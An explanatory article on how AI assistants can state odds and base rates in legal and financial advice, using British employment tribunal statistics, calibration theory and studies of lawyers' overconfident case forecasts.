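# Communicating outcome probabilities and base rates in AI legal and financial advice

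## Base rates, individual odds and calibration

A worker who has just lost a job may ask an AI assistant, "I was dismissed without warning. Will I win, and how much will I get?" Here, "assistant" means any AI system, general or specialised, that answers a person's legal or financial questions in conversation. To answer the worker, the assistant has to give an outcome forecast, which is a probability for a particular result in a particular case, given before anyone knows the result. Lawyers and financial advisers have long had to make these forecasts for their clients, and statisticians have developed ways to test them. The ideas involved are individually simple but easy to confuse in conversation.

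The worker has asked for several forecasts. They want to know whether the employer will offer a settlement and, if not, whether an employment tribunal, which hears workplace claims in Britain, will find the dismissal unfair. They also want to know how much they would receive, what the claim would cost and how long it would take. *Before you go to the tribunal*, by the British charity Citizens Advice, has separate pages for costs, compensation, early conciliation and settlement agreements. This separation is sensible because the outlook can be good on one question and bad on another. *Understanding the Cost of Bringing an Unfair Dismissal Claim*, by the law firm Nelsons, explains that a worker who wins can still have their compensation reduced, even to nothing, if they contributed to the dismissal or made too little effort to limit their loss. A worker who settles can receive a decent sum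 without any ruling on the claim. Delay matters too, with 70,000 single claims open at the end of June 2026 according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026).

Someone who will probably win a claim may still do better to settle. Suppose a worker has a 60% chance of winning £6,000 and would pay £2,000 in legal fees, win or lose. Over many such cases, the average return is £3,600 (60% of £6,000) minus the fees, or £1,600. A settlement offer of £2,500 today is more than that average.

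### Which past cases to count

A forecast usually starts with a base rate, the share of past cases in a stated group that ended in a given outcome. The group is called the reference class. Suppose Dana, a warehouse worker, lost her job after three years. Her employer held no disciplinary meeting, and she has no lawyer. The figures below are invented, and each row describes a group her claim could belong to.

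| Past unfair dismissal claims | Number | Won at a hearing | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims lodged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Claims that reached a decision at a hearing | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Decided claims, worker had no lawyer | 800 | 280 | 35% |
| Decided claims, employer held no meeting | 250 | 175 | 70% |
| Decided claims, no lawyer, no meeting, warehouse job | 4 | 3 | 75% |

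An assistant could quote Dana anything from 10% to 75%, and each percentage would be correct. The 10% counts everyone who settled or gave up as not winning, including those who received money. The 75% comes from the group most like her, but it is based on four people, and it would be 50% if one of the winners had lost.

A person belongs to many groups with different base rates, so the estimate of their individual odds depends on which group is used. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) give the example of an insurer that wants to know the chance that a woman called Alice will die within a year. Her age, blood pressure, job and marital status each put her in a different group with a different death rate. Using everything known about her leaves a group too small to give a reliable rate. No one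 can measure her individual probability directly either, because she lives through the year only once and either dies or survives.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that a forecaster can't escape the problem by ignoring the statistics and judging the case on its facts. He argued that accounts of probability as a degree of belief, among others, run into their own versions of it. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, makes the related point that every probability comes from first picking out some features of a situation and then turning them into a number, and that different people can reasonably pick different features. This choice can matter a lot in medicine, where Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, reviewed evidence that valid prediction methods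 can give the same patient very different risks.

Some numbers are still better than others. Roth and his co-authors prove that two forecasters who share the same data cannot go on disagreeing about large numbers of people. Where their forecasts differ widely, they can find a large group for which one forecaster's average is well above the other's, then check that group's outcomes to show that at least one of them is wrong. They correct the faulty forecasts and repeat until they agree about almost everyone. In Dana's case, one adviser might say 35% because she has no lawyer and another 70% because there was no meeting. They could look up past claims with both features. If 33 of 60 such claims had succeeded, the rate would be 55% and both advisers would have to revise their forecasts. The procedure doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the two can agree while their forecasts are still wrong,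 and they will still differ about a few people.

A reference class can also go out of date. According to the government guidance page *Unfair dismissal rights*, British employees will need six months' service for ordinary protection against unfair dismissal from 1 January 2027, instead of the current two years. The cap on compensatory awards will also be removed. Past cases will then be a poor match for someone dismissed after eight months, and past awards will be a doubtful guide for a high earner whose losses exceed the old cap.

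### Cases that never reach a verdict

People tend to use "the odds of winning" to mean the win rate at hearings, which is the second row of Dana's table. That rate leaves out most disputes. Acas, the public body that conciliates between workers and employers, reports that 68% of the notifications it received in late 2025 did not become tribunal claims, and that 80% of cases in early 2026 did not proceed to a hearing. When a case settles, no judge finds for either side, so the win rate does not include it.

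This would do little harm if cases dropped out at random. Suppose, though, that 100 workers have claims, 50 strong and 50 weak, and that a strong claim would succeed at a hearing 80% of the time and a weak one 20%. If all 100 went to a hearing, 50 would win. But employers can often tell which claims are strong, and they settle 40 of those and only 10 of the weak ones. That leaves 10 strong claims and 40 weak ones. Eight from each group succeed, so workers win 16 of the 50 hearings, or 32%. A worker with a strong claim who reads that figure will badly underestimate her chance of winning, and she may accept far too little in a settlement. This distortion is called a selection effect, and it arises because the cases counted differ from those of the people asking.

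Lawyers and economists have argued about the size and direction of the effect since 1984, when George Priest and Benjamin Klein published a model of which disputes go to trial. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) reviews the model's history since then. In the model, each side estimates the claimant's chance of winning, and the case goes to trial only if the claimant's estimate exceeds the defendant's by a large enough margin. That margin is the two sides' combined extra cost of a trial, divided by the sum at stake. With £20,000 at stake and £6,000 of extra costs, it is 30 percentage points. If the worker thinks she has a 70% chance and the employer puts it at 60%, they should settle. If they each bear half the extra costs, she expects to gain £11,000 from a trial (£14,000 less £3,000) and the employer expects to lose £15,000 (£12,000 plus £3,000), so any settlement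 between those two sums suits both.

Estimates that far apart are most likely when a case could go either way, so Priest and Klein predicted that claimants would tend to win about half of the cases tried. Klerman and Lee find only modest support for this prediction. Nearly all the studies that have looked for a 50% win rate have found a different rate, so an assistant should not default to "about even" when it lacks data.

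The broader claim, that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, has held up much better. In one study of American medical malpractice claims, experts read the files of both settled and tried cases and judged whether the doctors had made an error. Claims in which they found an error went to trial 10% of the time, compared with 23% of claims in which they found none, the same pattern as in the invented example. The effect can also run the other way. Klerman studied thirteenth-century private prosecutions from a period when judges had started taking jury verdicts even where the parties had settled. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the cases that had not settled and 37% in those that had. A study of New York City cases, which used confidential settlement figures that researchers can rarely obtain, found little or no selection. Estimating the odds for everyone with a claim from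 the win rate at hearings therefore requires finding out who settled and why, and no rule of thumb can replace that information.

### What a typical award is

If five people win awards of £2,000, £4,000, £6,000, £8,000 and £80,000, the mean award is £20,000 (the £100,000 total divided by five). The median, the middle award in order of size, is £6,000. Four of the five winners receive less than half the mean because the largest award raises it so much. If that award were £800,000, the mean would rise to £164,000 and the median would still be £6,000.

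Real awards are skewed in the same way. The law firm MFMac (2026) reports that in the latest published figures for unfair dismissal, from 2023/24, the median award was £6,746 and the mean was £13,749. The mean is the right figure for an insurer that pays all the awards, since multiplying it by the number of awards gives the total cost. For one worker estimating her own award, the median is closer to a typical result.

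Both figures usually cover only people who won. Including five people who lost at their hearings and received nothing lowers the mean for all ten to £10,000 and the median to £1,000, halfway between zero and the smallest award. "The average award is £20,000" and "half of the people who went to a hearing got £1,000 or less" describe the same ten people, but a hopeful user will understand them very differently.

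### Whether the odds prove right

A 70% chance of winning is consistent with losing three times in ten, so a client who loses may feel misled even if the forecast was sound. You can't tell from one result whether it was. Checking requires many forecasts and a record of how each case ended.

Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is the first thing to check. A forecaster is well calibrated if claims given a 70% chance succeed about 70% of the time, and likewise for claims given 20% or 90%. If too few of the 70% claims succeed, the forecaster is overconfident.

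A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated while knowing nothing about anyone's case. Suppose 100 workers go to a hearing and 40 win. A forecaster who told each of them the base rate of 40% would be perfectly calibrated, even though a worker with a signed confession from her manager would get the same number as a worker filmed stealing stock. As Höltgen puts it, calibration lets a person know how many events will occur without knowing which ones. That is enough for a trade union to budget for all 100 hearings, but much less useful to a worker deciding whether to bring her own claim.

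The first forecaster lacks discrimination, which in statistics means the ability to give higher probabilities to cases that succeed than to cases that fail. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a guide for medical researchers, describes it as separating people at high risk from those at low risk, and treats both discrimination and calibration as things researchers must check. Suppose a second forecaster reads the files of the same 100 workers, tells 40 of them that they have a 70% chance of winning, and tells the other 60 that they have a 20% chance. If 28 workers in the first group and 12 in the second win, this forecaster is exactly as well calibrated as the first one and far more useful.

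A forecaster can also have discrimination without calibration, which may be the more dangerous fault in an adviser. Suppose a third forecaster sorts the workers into the same two groups but tells the first group 95% and the second 60%. The ranking is as good as before, but the forecasts imply 74 winners in total and there are 40. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a measure of ranking stays the same when a language model inflates all its confidence scores by the same amount. But the workers see a percentage rather than a ranking, so 60 people whose real chances are one in five now believe that they will probably win.

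Calibration scores need care when results are few. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast is useless. A better-informed forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each and the others about 0.5%, and one of the five is elected. Since one in five is 20%, this forecaster appears less well calibrated than the uninformed one. This is partly because a single conclave can only produce a rate of 0% or 20% among five candidates, so the result could not match the 10% forecast. Testing that forecast would take many conclaves, just as testing an assistant's 70% estimate for a claim would take many finished claims.

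## Working out a dismissed worker's odds from British tribunal figures

Official statistics can replace some of the invented counts in Dana's table, but not the one she would most want. In Great Britain, a worker must usually notify Acas before bringing an unfair dismissal claim. Acas first tries to settle the dispute, a stage called early conciliation. If that fails, the worker can lodge a claim, which Acas keeps trying to settle. Workers leave at every stage, some with money and some with nothing, so an estimate of the odds has to start with how many leave at each stage.

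### From 100 notifications to six hearings

Of every 100 workers who notify Acas, 68 never lodge a claim and 32 do, according to Acas' *Early conciliation and employment tribunal data for England, Scotland, and Wales*. Since 80% of claims end without a hearing, about six of the 100 workers (6.4) reach one.

Dana's figures differ a little, because Acas sorts cases into tracks by complexity. Unfair dismissal belongs on the standard track, unless the worker also alleges discrimination or whistleblowing, which puts the case on the open track. The standard-track shares are 71% and 81%. The table below applies both pairs of shares to 100 notifications and uses Acas' counts of settlements to divide the people who left. Because of rounding, the rows don't always add up exactly.

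| Out of 100 notifications | All cases | Standard track |
|---|---|---|
| No claim, settled through Acas | 10 | 15 |
| No claim, no settlement through Acas | 58 | 56 |
| Claim lodged, then settled through Acas | 18 | 17 |
| Claim lodged, then withdrawn | 8 | 7 |
| Claim left for a hearing | 6 | 6 |

The two percentages behind each column describe different people. The first covers workers who contacted Acas in late 2025, and the second covers claims that ended in early 2026, some of which began long before. The backlog also distorts the second percentage. A claim that settles can end within months, while one that needs a hearing may wait for years, so as the queue grows, claims that end quickly are overrepresented in any one quarter's figures. The share of today's claims that will reach a hearing may well be above 20%. On the other hand, Acas counts only settlements and withdrawals as ending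 without a hearing, so the six probably include some claims that a tribunal threw out before hearing the evidence.

According to Acas' annual report, as quoted in the law firm didlaw's *Why has there been such a huge increase in notifications to Acas* (2026), 7% of tribunal cases involving Acas resulted in a hearing. This is close to the 6.4 in the calculation, but it is only a rough check because it is not clear what the 7% is a share of. The same report recorded a 27% rise in demand for Acas' services, which some people attribute to AI. Whatever the cause, a rise that steep could change the mix of people complaining, and therefore the base rate.

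More than half of the workers in the table neither lodge a claim nor settle through Acas, and this is the group about which least is known. Some will have reached a private deal, found a better job or learned that they had no case. Others will have missed the deadline or given up. The statistics do not separate these outcomes, so an assistant would be guessing if it said that all of these workers failed or that all their problems went away.

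Withdrawals are also ambiguous, because a worker may withdraw after giving up or after the employer has paid her. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* reports that between November 2023 and March 2024, a large number of claimants withdrew equal pay claims against Glasgow City Council after a settlement, which sharply increased the national total of completed claims. Counting those withdrawals as defeats would treat claimants who obtained a settlement as if they had lost.

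The table also shows that settlements become much more common once a worker has lodged a claim. Acas settles about 15% of standard-track disputes before a claim, but 57% of the standard-track claims that reach an outcome. Part of the gap must come from selection, since people with weak cases are more likely to drop out early. But Fraser Butlin, Barnard and Menashe found in *Reimagining Employment Dispute Resolution and Enforcement* that early conciliation often becomes a tick-box exercise, partly because employers wait to see whether the worker is serious. An employer who stays silent during early conciliation may still make an offer later.

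### What counts as success

Whistleblowing claims provide the fullest public illustration of how much a "success rate" can vary with how it is calculated. In *‘Only 3% of whistleblowing claims are successful at hearing’* (England, 2023), the barrister Joseph England challenges that widely quoted figure using the Ministry of Justice's breakdown of 1,961 claims from 2020–21, the last year for which it published outcomes by type of claim. The rates below are all based on that breakdown. In the last two rows, "winning" includes the 1% of claimants who obtained a default judgment.

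| What counts as success | Out of which claims | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Winning at a hearing | All claims | 3% |
| Winning at a hearing | Claims won or lost at a hearing | 23% |
| Winning, or settling through Acas | All claims | 37% |
| Winning, settling through Acas, or withdrawing | All claims | 65% |

England thinks a high percentage of withdrawals are likely to be settlements, which would put the share of claimants who get something nearer to 65% than 37%. The data cannot confirm this. If only half of the withdrawals involved a payment, the share would be 51%. The breakdown also doesn't include settlement amounts, so a claimant who accepted £500 counts the same as one who got a year's pay.

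The choice of denominator can even change which side seems to be winning. Hudson Contract's *Huge rise in tribunal claims in 2020-21* (2021) added in its headline that "less than one in 10 are successful". That fits the official figure of 8% for all types of claim that year. But only 5% of claims were unsuccessful at a hearing. Most of the rest settled or stopped before a judge decided them, and among claimants who got a decision at a hearing, winners outnumbered losers by eight to five.

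### The missing win rate

Eight wins to five losses is a win rate of 62%, which is probably too high for the six unfair dismissal hearings in the funnel. The all-claims figure includes disputes about unpaid wages and holiday pay, which often depend on a payslip, whereas a dismissal case depends on whether the employer acted reasonably. Jersey has its own employment law and a small tribunal, but its results show a similar pattern. Bailiwick Express (2022) reported that in 2021 claims for unpaid wages and holiday pay were among the most likely to succeed at a Jersey hearing, and unfair dismissal claims were among the most likely to fail.

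The Ministry of Justice stopped publishing outcomes for each type of claim, in a table called ET_3, after March 2021, when the tribunals moved to an interim database that held less information. *Unfair Dismissal* (2024), on the parliamentary records website Parallel Parliament, reproduces a written answer in which the justice minister Lord Bellamy refers a questioner to that table. The site's fuller list of figures shows that 889 unfair dismissal claims succeeded at a hearing in 2020–21, compared with 2,883 in 2013–14.

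Tribunal fees, which claimants had to pay from 2013 to 2017, and early conciliation, which began in 2014, both reduced the number of cases that judges decided, so the fall in those counts does not mean that claims became harder to win. The list also leaves out claimants who lost, so it gives no win rate. New Law Journal's *Employment by numbers* (2021) reports 23,904 unfair dismissal complaints in 2020–21. Dividing that year's 889 wins by its new complaints gives 3.7%, but judges had not yet considered most of those complaints, and the pandemic had slowed proceedings.

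Hansard (1982), the official record of Parliament, gives an older figure that at least has the right form. In 1980, 2,798 unfair dismissal claims succeeded and 7,325 failed, a win rate of 28% that leaves out people who settled or withdrew. The law and the workforce have changed a great deal since then, so the figure is useful mainly as a warning against assuming 62%.

No newer figures show outcomes by claim type. When the ministry answered the question in Parliament, it hoped to bring them back at the end of that calendar year. The September 2026 edition of *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* again breaks down some figures by claim type, including new claims, completed claims and waiting times, but only for single claims on the newest case system. It gives success rates for benefit and immigration appeals but not for employment claims. The next edition is due on 10 December 2026, and an assistant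 that answers these questions should check it.

Current evidence supports only a rough estimate of the win rate at hearing for unfair dismissal, between 25% and 60%. At that rate, one to three of the 100 standard-track workers win at a hearing. About a third of the 100 either win or settle through Acas. Among the 29 who lodge a claim, roughly two in three win or settle that way. An assistant could truthfully give Dana any of these figures, but the one she needs depends on whether she has contacted Acas, lodged a claim or received a hearing date.

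The ministry has also suspended its tables on compensation, costs and legal representation while it merges data from two systems. The last figures before the suspension, a median award of £6,746 and a mean of £13,749, come from 646 awards in 2023/24 and cover only cases on the older system. New single claims had gone onto the replacement system from 2022, so the 646 awards probably came mostly from claims that had already been waiting a long time. These may not resemble the claims that tribunals dealt with faster.

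### A new law and an old base rate

The gaps will soon matter more, because the law behind the old figures is about to change. Forbes Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) confirms that ministers have made the regulations introducing the six-month qualifying period and removing the limit on compensatory awards on 1 January 2027. Whether the new rules apply depends on the date the job ends, which, as an employment law briefing on Mondaq explains, is the day notice runs out if the employer gave notice. A worker with a year's service who gets a month's notice on 10 December 2026 will therefore come under the new rules, but a colleague with the same service who is dismissed without notice that day will not.

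Acas' *Employment Rights Act 2025* says that since 1 October 2026 workers have had six months to bring a tribunal claim instead of three, though the old limit may still apply to problems that began earlier. Seery (2026), a lawyer at the trade union law firm Thompsons, adds that the six-month limit applies if the act complained of fell on or after that date. A base rate doesn't help someone who has missed the deadline, so an assistant should ask when the dismissal happened before it discusses the odds.

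The government's *Factsheet* on unfair dismissal estimates that 6.3 million employees have between six months' and two years' service. From January most of them will be able to bring ordinary unfair dismissal claims for the first time. Their awards could well be smaller, since one part of an unfair dismissal award rises with length of service. Their win rate could be higher or lower. Employers who are used to dismissing newer staff without much procedure may lose many early cases and then become more careful.

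Removing the cap will affect fewer people, but by larger amounts. The current limit is £123,543 or 52 weeks' gross pay, whichever is lower, so for someone earning £28,000 it is £28,000. The *Factsheet* says that few awards reach it, and the median award would barely move if those few grew. More high-value cases brought by high earners could go to a hearing, though, because in Priest and Klein's model a smaller disagreement about the odds is enough to cause a trial when more money is in dispute.

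The change may also shift cases between categories. Discrimination awards have no cap, and the government believes that this has encouraged dismissed workers to allege discrimination too. If fewer do so after January, some valuable cases will move from Acas' open track to its standard track, and the standard-track averages will rise even though no individual's odds have improved. The longer time limit also makes the figures misleading. Acas counts a dispute as having avoided a claim if the worker has not lodged one by the time Acas publishes its figures, but workers with six months to act may not have done so yet.

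### What a hearing is worth

A worker deciding whether to continue with a claim needs a calculation that combines the odds of winning with the money at stake. The one below starts with the mean award, which is the right average for this purpose, and assumes that Dana has an even chance of winning. It also assumes a two-year wait, £3,000 in legal fees whatever the result, and a 5% chance that she has to pay some of her employer's costs.

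| Step | Average value to Dana |
|---|---|
| Mean award, 2023/24 | £13,749 |
| 50% chance of winning | £6,875 |
| 57% of the money awarded is actually paid | £3,919 |
| Two-year wait, discounted at 4% a year | £3,623 |
| Less £3,000 in legal fees | £623 |
| Less a 5% risk of a £3,000 costs order | £473 |

The risk of a costs order is the smallest part of the estimate, and the evidence for treating it as small is fairly good. Each side normally pays its own lawyers in an employment tribunal. MFMac's *Employment tribunal award statistics published* (2024) reports 192 costs awards in 2023/24, 153 of them to the party defending the claim, with a median of £3,000. The largest was £72,386, so the risk matters for someone who behaves badly or pursues a hopeless case. But an assistant that tells every worker she could end up paying her employer's lawyers frightens people with a rare outcome.

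Non-payment reduces a worker's expected payout far more, and the evidence on it is old. The 2013 government study *Payment of Tribunal Awards* found that 49% of successful claimants had been paid in full, 16% in part and 35% not at all. If those paid in part received half on average, 57% of the money arrived. An assistant should not apply that figure to everyone, because a hospital or a supermarket chain will almost certainly pay, while a café that has since closed may never pay. Asking who the employer is will improve the estimate more than calculating the win rate to another decimal place.

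The two-year wait may be optimistic. Fraser Butlin and her co-authors report that claims take two to three years in some parts of the country, and Employment Law & Settlement Agreement Solicitors' *Employment Tribunal Backlog Reaches Record High* (2026) describes hearings stretching into 2029. The official figures make these delays believable. Tribunals completed 6,100 single claims between April and June 2026 and had 70,000 open at the end of June. At that pace they would need almost three years to clear the queue even if no new claims arrived, and 14,000 arrived in those three months. In Dana's calculation the delay costs only about £300, but the discount rate does not account for the strain of waiting three years for a ruling or the effect of the delay on witnesses' memories.

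The total depends heavily on the assumptions. If Dana's employer is certain to pay and she represents herself without lowering her chance of winning, a hearing is worth about £6,200 to her on average. If instead only her chance of winning changes, from 50% to 25%, she would lose about £1,300 on average. Using the median award instead of the mean also makes the total negative, which suggests that a worker with a typical loss should think hard before paying £3,000 for a lawyer.

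These figures estimate what a hearing is worth, but most claims end before one. If the employer would have to spend £8,000 on its defence and would pay any award in full, continuing to a hearing would cost it about £14,000 on average, after the same discount for delay, because it can rarely recover its fees even if it wins. Certain payment would also make the hearing worth more to Dana, about £3,200 instead of £473. Any settlement between about £3,200 and £14,000 would therefore leave both sides better off than a hearing. England makes the same point about "commercial reality" in explaining why so many claims settle. An employer may pay to settle a claim it would probably have defeated, so a settlement isn't a reliable sign that the claim had merit.

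### Where the odds are better than people fear

Tribunals also hear appeals against government decisions, for which the official figures are more recent and often more encouraging. Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is a benefit for people with a disability or long-term health condition. The tribunal changed the decision in the claimant's favour in 67% of PIP appeals that reached a hearing between April and June 2026. People who assume that a government department's refusal is probably right may therefore underestimate their chances at a hearing.

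The selection effect is weaker here than in employment cases. Of all the social security and child support appeals that ended in those months, 65% went to a hearing, so the success rate at hearings covers most people who appealed. It leaves out people who accepted the first decision, who may have had weaker cases or less energy. The rate also varied by benefit, from 59% for Disability Living Allowance to 46% for Employment and Support Allowance and 45% for Universal Credit. A decision in the claimant's favour does not always award the full amount. The average appeal took 37 weeks.

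Asylum appeals are harder. Judges allowed 39% of the asylum and protection appeals they decided in the same quarter, and these appeals took 72 weeks on average. The denominator matters here too, because judges decided only 45% of all the immigration and asylum appeals that ended. Another 29% were withdrawn, and the tribunal struck out 17% because nobody had paid the fee. An appellant can avoid a strike-out by paying on time or finding out whether the fee applies to them, so the 17% should not lower anyone's estimate of their chances on the merits.

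An appeal can be worth making even when the success rate is below 50%. Dana is weighing a few thousand pounds against her fees and her time. For a person who faces removal to a country where they fear persecution, a 39% chance may be the best one available. An assistant that told both of them "you will probably lose" would be accurate, but it would be giving terrible advice to at least the asylum seeker.

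### Whether low figures put off good claims

One objection to quoting any of these rates is that low numbers deter people with strong claims. A worker who reads that 3% of cases like hers succeed may never contact Acas. Her employer then pays nothing, and neither does the next employer who behaves the same way. The statistics don't show this harm because they don't record her decision. If people with strong claims drop out, the remaining claims will be weaker on average, so the published rate could fall and deter still more workers. An assistant that gives the same figure to very large numbers of people would speed this up.

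None of the nine discrimination allegations that went to a final hearing at the Jersey tribunal in 2021 succeeded. According to Bailiwick Express, Elena Moran, who chairs the tribunal, stressed that this did not make redress unlikely, since many cases settle before the final hearing and the claimants receive compensation.

Most of the reply should answer the worker's question about her odds. The most damaging figures are low because they count everyone who settled as someone who didn't win, so the reply should give her the rate for her own stage of the process and the share who settle. For a worker who has already lodged a standard-track claim, "about two in three end in a settlement through Acas or a win" is better supported than "3% succeed", and it is far less likely to scare her away from a good claim. Without any numbers, she would rely on her own guess, and someone with a weak case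 and high hopes could then spend £3,000 and two years before learning that the case was weak.

The reply does not fully answer the objection, because some figures are discouraging even with the right denominator. About 23% of whistleblowing claims that reach a hearing succeed. England notes that some lawyers would explain this by the difficulty of proving such claims and the early settlement of strong ones, and others by the number of people who bring claims with poor prospects. The figure is consistent with both explanations. If the first is right, a worker with emails that prove her case should mostly ignore it. If the second is right, the worker with no evidence is the one who should worry. Either way, the assistant has to ask what evidence she has before the rate is much use to her.

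## How well lawyers and a statistical model predict American civil cases

Dana could consult a lawyer, who would read her documents, ask what her employer is likely to argue and estimate her chances. The lawyer would know far more about her case than tribunal statistics can show. Researchers in the United States have tested whether lawyers with this kind of knowledge forecast accurately and, more recently, whether a statistical model can forecast well from court files.

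### What 481 lawyers expected

For *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues recruited lawyers in 44 states who expected to take a case to trial within six to twelve months. Each lawyer named the minimum result that would count as a win, then estimated the chance, from 0 to 100%, of achieving at least that result. After the cases ended, the researchers asked for the outcomes and compared them with the lawyers' original goals. They obtained outcomes for 481 cases, 337 civil and 144 criminal.

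On average, the lawyers gave themselves a 64% chance of reaching their goal, and 57% of them reached it. The outcome matched the goal in 32% of cases, exceeded it in 24% and fell short in 44%. In the civil cases alone, average confidence was 65% and the success rate was 57%. These success rates aren't win rates in the usual sense, because each lawyer chose the goal and 59% of the cases settled.

The seven-point gap combines errors in opposite directions. The 65 lawyers who put their chances at 45% or lower gave an average estimate of 27%, but 48% of them succeeded. The other 416 lawyers were about 70% confident on average and succeeded about 58% of the time. Lawyers who gave chances between 46% and 65% were roughly right. However, those who were 86–100% confident reached their goals only 70% of the time, according to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study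 finds*.

That press release also says that lawyers with confidence above 65% were less likely to meet their goals than less confident colleagues. In the paper's own figures, however, success rose from 48% in the least confident group to 70% in the most confident, so the forecasts were of some use in telling stronger cases from weaker ones. But the stated chances rose by at least 59 percentage points between the same two groups, while success rose by only 22. A client whose lawyer says "90%" therefore has a better chance than one whose lawyer gives low odds, but probably not a 90% chance.

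The results also differed by side. "Plaintiff" is the American term for the person who brings a civil claim, and the table's last column gives the share of lawyers who said afterwards that they had reached their goal.

| Lawyer acting for | Average stated chance | Reached the goal | Believed they had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiff | 65% | 52% | 60% |
| Civil defendant | 65% | 63% | 70% |
| Prosecution | 73% | 67% | 77% |
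| Criminal defendant | 50% | 44% | 60% |

Plaintiffs' lawyers overestimated their chances by about 13 percentage points, and civil defendants' lawyers by about 3. With 182 lawyers in one group and 155 in the other, chance could explain some of the difference. Still, someone in Dana's position would be hiring a plaintiffs' lawyer, and that group had the larger error.

### Why experience did not help

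Experience made no measurable difference to lawyers' calibration. Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were 63% confident on average, and 55% of them succeeded. Less experienced lawyers were 65% confident on average, and 57% of them succeeded.

The last column of the table suggests a reason, which is that many of these lawyers did not notice when they were wrong and so could not learn from it. The interviewers didn't remind them of their original goals, and some lawyers claimed to have met goals they had plainly missed. Two-thirds of the 208 lawyers who fell short said they were somewhat or very pleased with the result. A lawyer who remembers most disappointments as successes could gain years of experience without seeing a need to lower their estimates.

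Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues offer other explanations. Senior lawyers may take on harder cases, and clients may expect a lawyer to sound confident. Years in practice are also a crude measure of expertise. An earlier Dutch study of criminal lawyers found that specialists were better calibrated than general practitioners, so experience with one kind of case may improve calibration more than general experience does.

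The researchers also tried to reduce the overconfidence. They asked 212 of the lawyers to think of reasons why they might miss their goal before giving a probability, and asked the other 269 only for a probability. Average confidence was 64.3% in both groups, and the lawyers who gave high estimates were about equally overconfident in each. Eighteen of the 212 gave no reasons. Only about 3% of the first reasons lawyers gave concerned the skill or preparation of the lawyers on either side.

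These findings mean that a lawyer's duty of candour cannot fully protect a client from inflated estimates, because the lawyer may sincerely believe them.

### Assigning a side at random

The survey doesn't show why the lawyers were overconfident. One possibility is that acting for a client changes how a lawyer sees the evidence. Another is that lawyers turn away claims they consider weak, so the lawyer who takes a claim is likely to be one who rates it highly. Lawyers would then look overconfident even if acting for a client didn't affect their judgment. Experiments can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to sides.

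In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) used a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Participants played either the plaintiff, who was claiming $100,000, or the defendant. Everyone read the same 27 pages of evidence and guessed how much a real judge had awarded after reading those pages. In the team's earlier experiments with this kind of dispute, plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as defendants'. Participants had not chosen their sides, so the role must have produced the difference.

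The 1997 experiment tested whether listing the weaknesses in their own case would bring the two sides' predictions closer together. Ninety-eight business students formed pairs and had 30 minutes to settle, and each side lost $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. Accurate guesses about the judge's award earned a reward. In 23 of the 49 pairs, the students first wrote down the weaknesses in their own case. This cut the average gap between the two sides' guesses from $21,783 to $4,676. Only one of these 23 pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26.

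In earlier research by the same team, telling participants about the bias did not reduce it. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought that they themselves were immune. If an assistant warns a worker that "people in your position tend to be optimistic", the worker may likewise assume that the warning applies to other people.

Those participants played the parties to a mostly factual dispute. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested law students who argued a point of law as advocates. Over six semesters, 391 students took part in a mock Supreme Court hearing of an insider trading case. In each group of three, one student argued for the government, one argued for the defendant and one played a judge. Each student then predicted who would win. About 50% of the students assigned to the government predicted a government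 win, compared with 20% of those assigned to the defendant and 40% of the judges.

The real Supreme Court never heard the case, so nobody can say which prediction was right, but the experiment can show bias without that answer. Randomly formed groups should make the same prediction on average, so a 30-point gap means that at least one group was biased. Most students made their predictions within 40 minutes of learning their role, and the gap was about as large in the one class that had learned theirs five days earlier. Spamann also reminded some students to answer as neutral observers. The gap was 26 points among those students and 31 points among students in the other in-class sessions, a difference well within the range of chance. Spamann notes that a 30-point gap is also consistent with most of the students being unbiased.

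Listing weaknesses worked well for business students but failed with practising lawyers. Goodman-Delahunty and her co-authors suspect that lawyers are more invested in real cases than students are in invented ones. The tasks also differed, because the students guessed a sum that a judge had already fixed, while the lawyers estimated whether they could reach a goal they had set and could still work towards. Asking a user to list weaknesses is still worthwhile because the answers contain facts the assistant needs, but the evidence that it makes the user more realistic is mixed.

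### Turning down a settlement

Overconfidence costs money when it leads someone to reject a good settlement offer. *Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) compares the final award with each side's last proposal in 2,054 California cases that went to trial or arbitration after negotiations failed. Suppose a defendant offers $50,000 and the plaintiff demands $100,000. The plaintiff should have accepted the offer if the award is $40,000, and the defendant should have paid the demand if it is $120,000. An award between $50,000 and $100,000 counts as no error.

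Plaintiffs did no better than the last offer in 61% of the cases, at an average cost of $43,100. Defendants did no better than the last demand in 24%, but at an average cost of $1.14 million. In the remaining 15%, both sides did better at trial than the other's proposal. These comparisons leave out trial expenses, so some of the parties who appear to have gained by going to trial probably lost money too.

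The 61% figure, often quoted as evidence that plaintiffs should settle, has two limitations. Kiser and colleagues recorded an offer of zero when the defendant had offered nothing, so a plaintiff who then lost at trial counts as having made an error even though there was no money to turn down. The sample also leaves out everyone who settled. People who reject an offer tend to expect a much better result at trial, so they probably make mistakes more often than plaintiffs in general.

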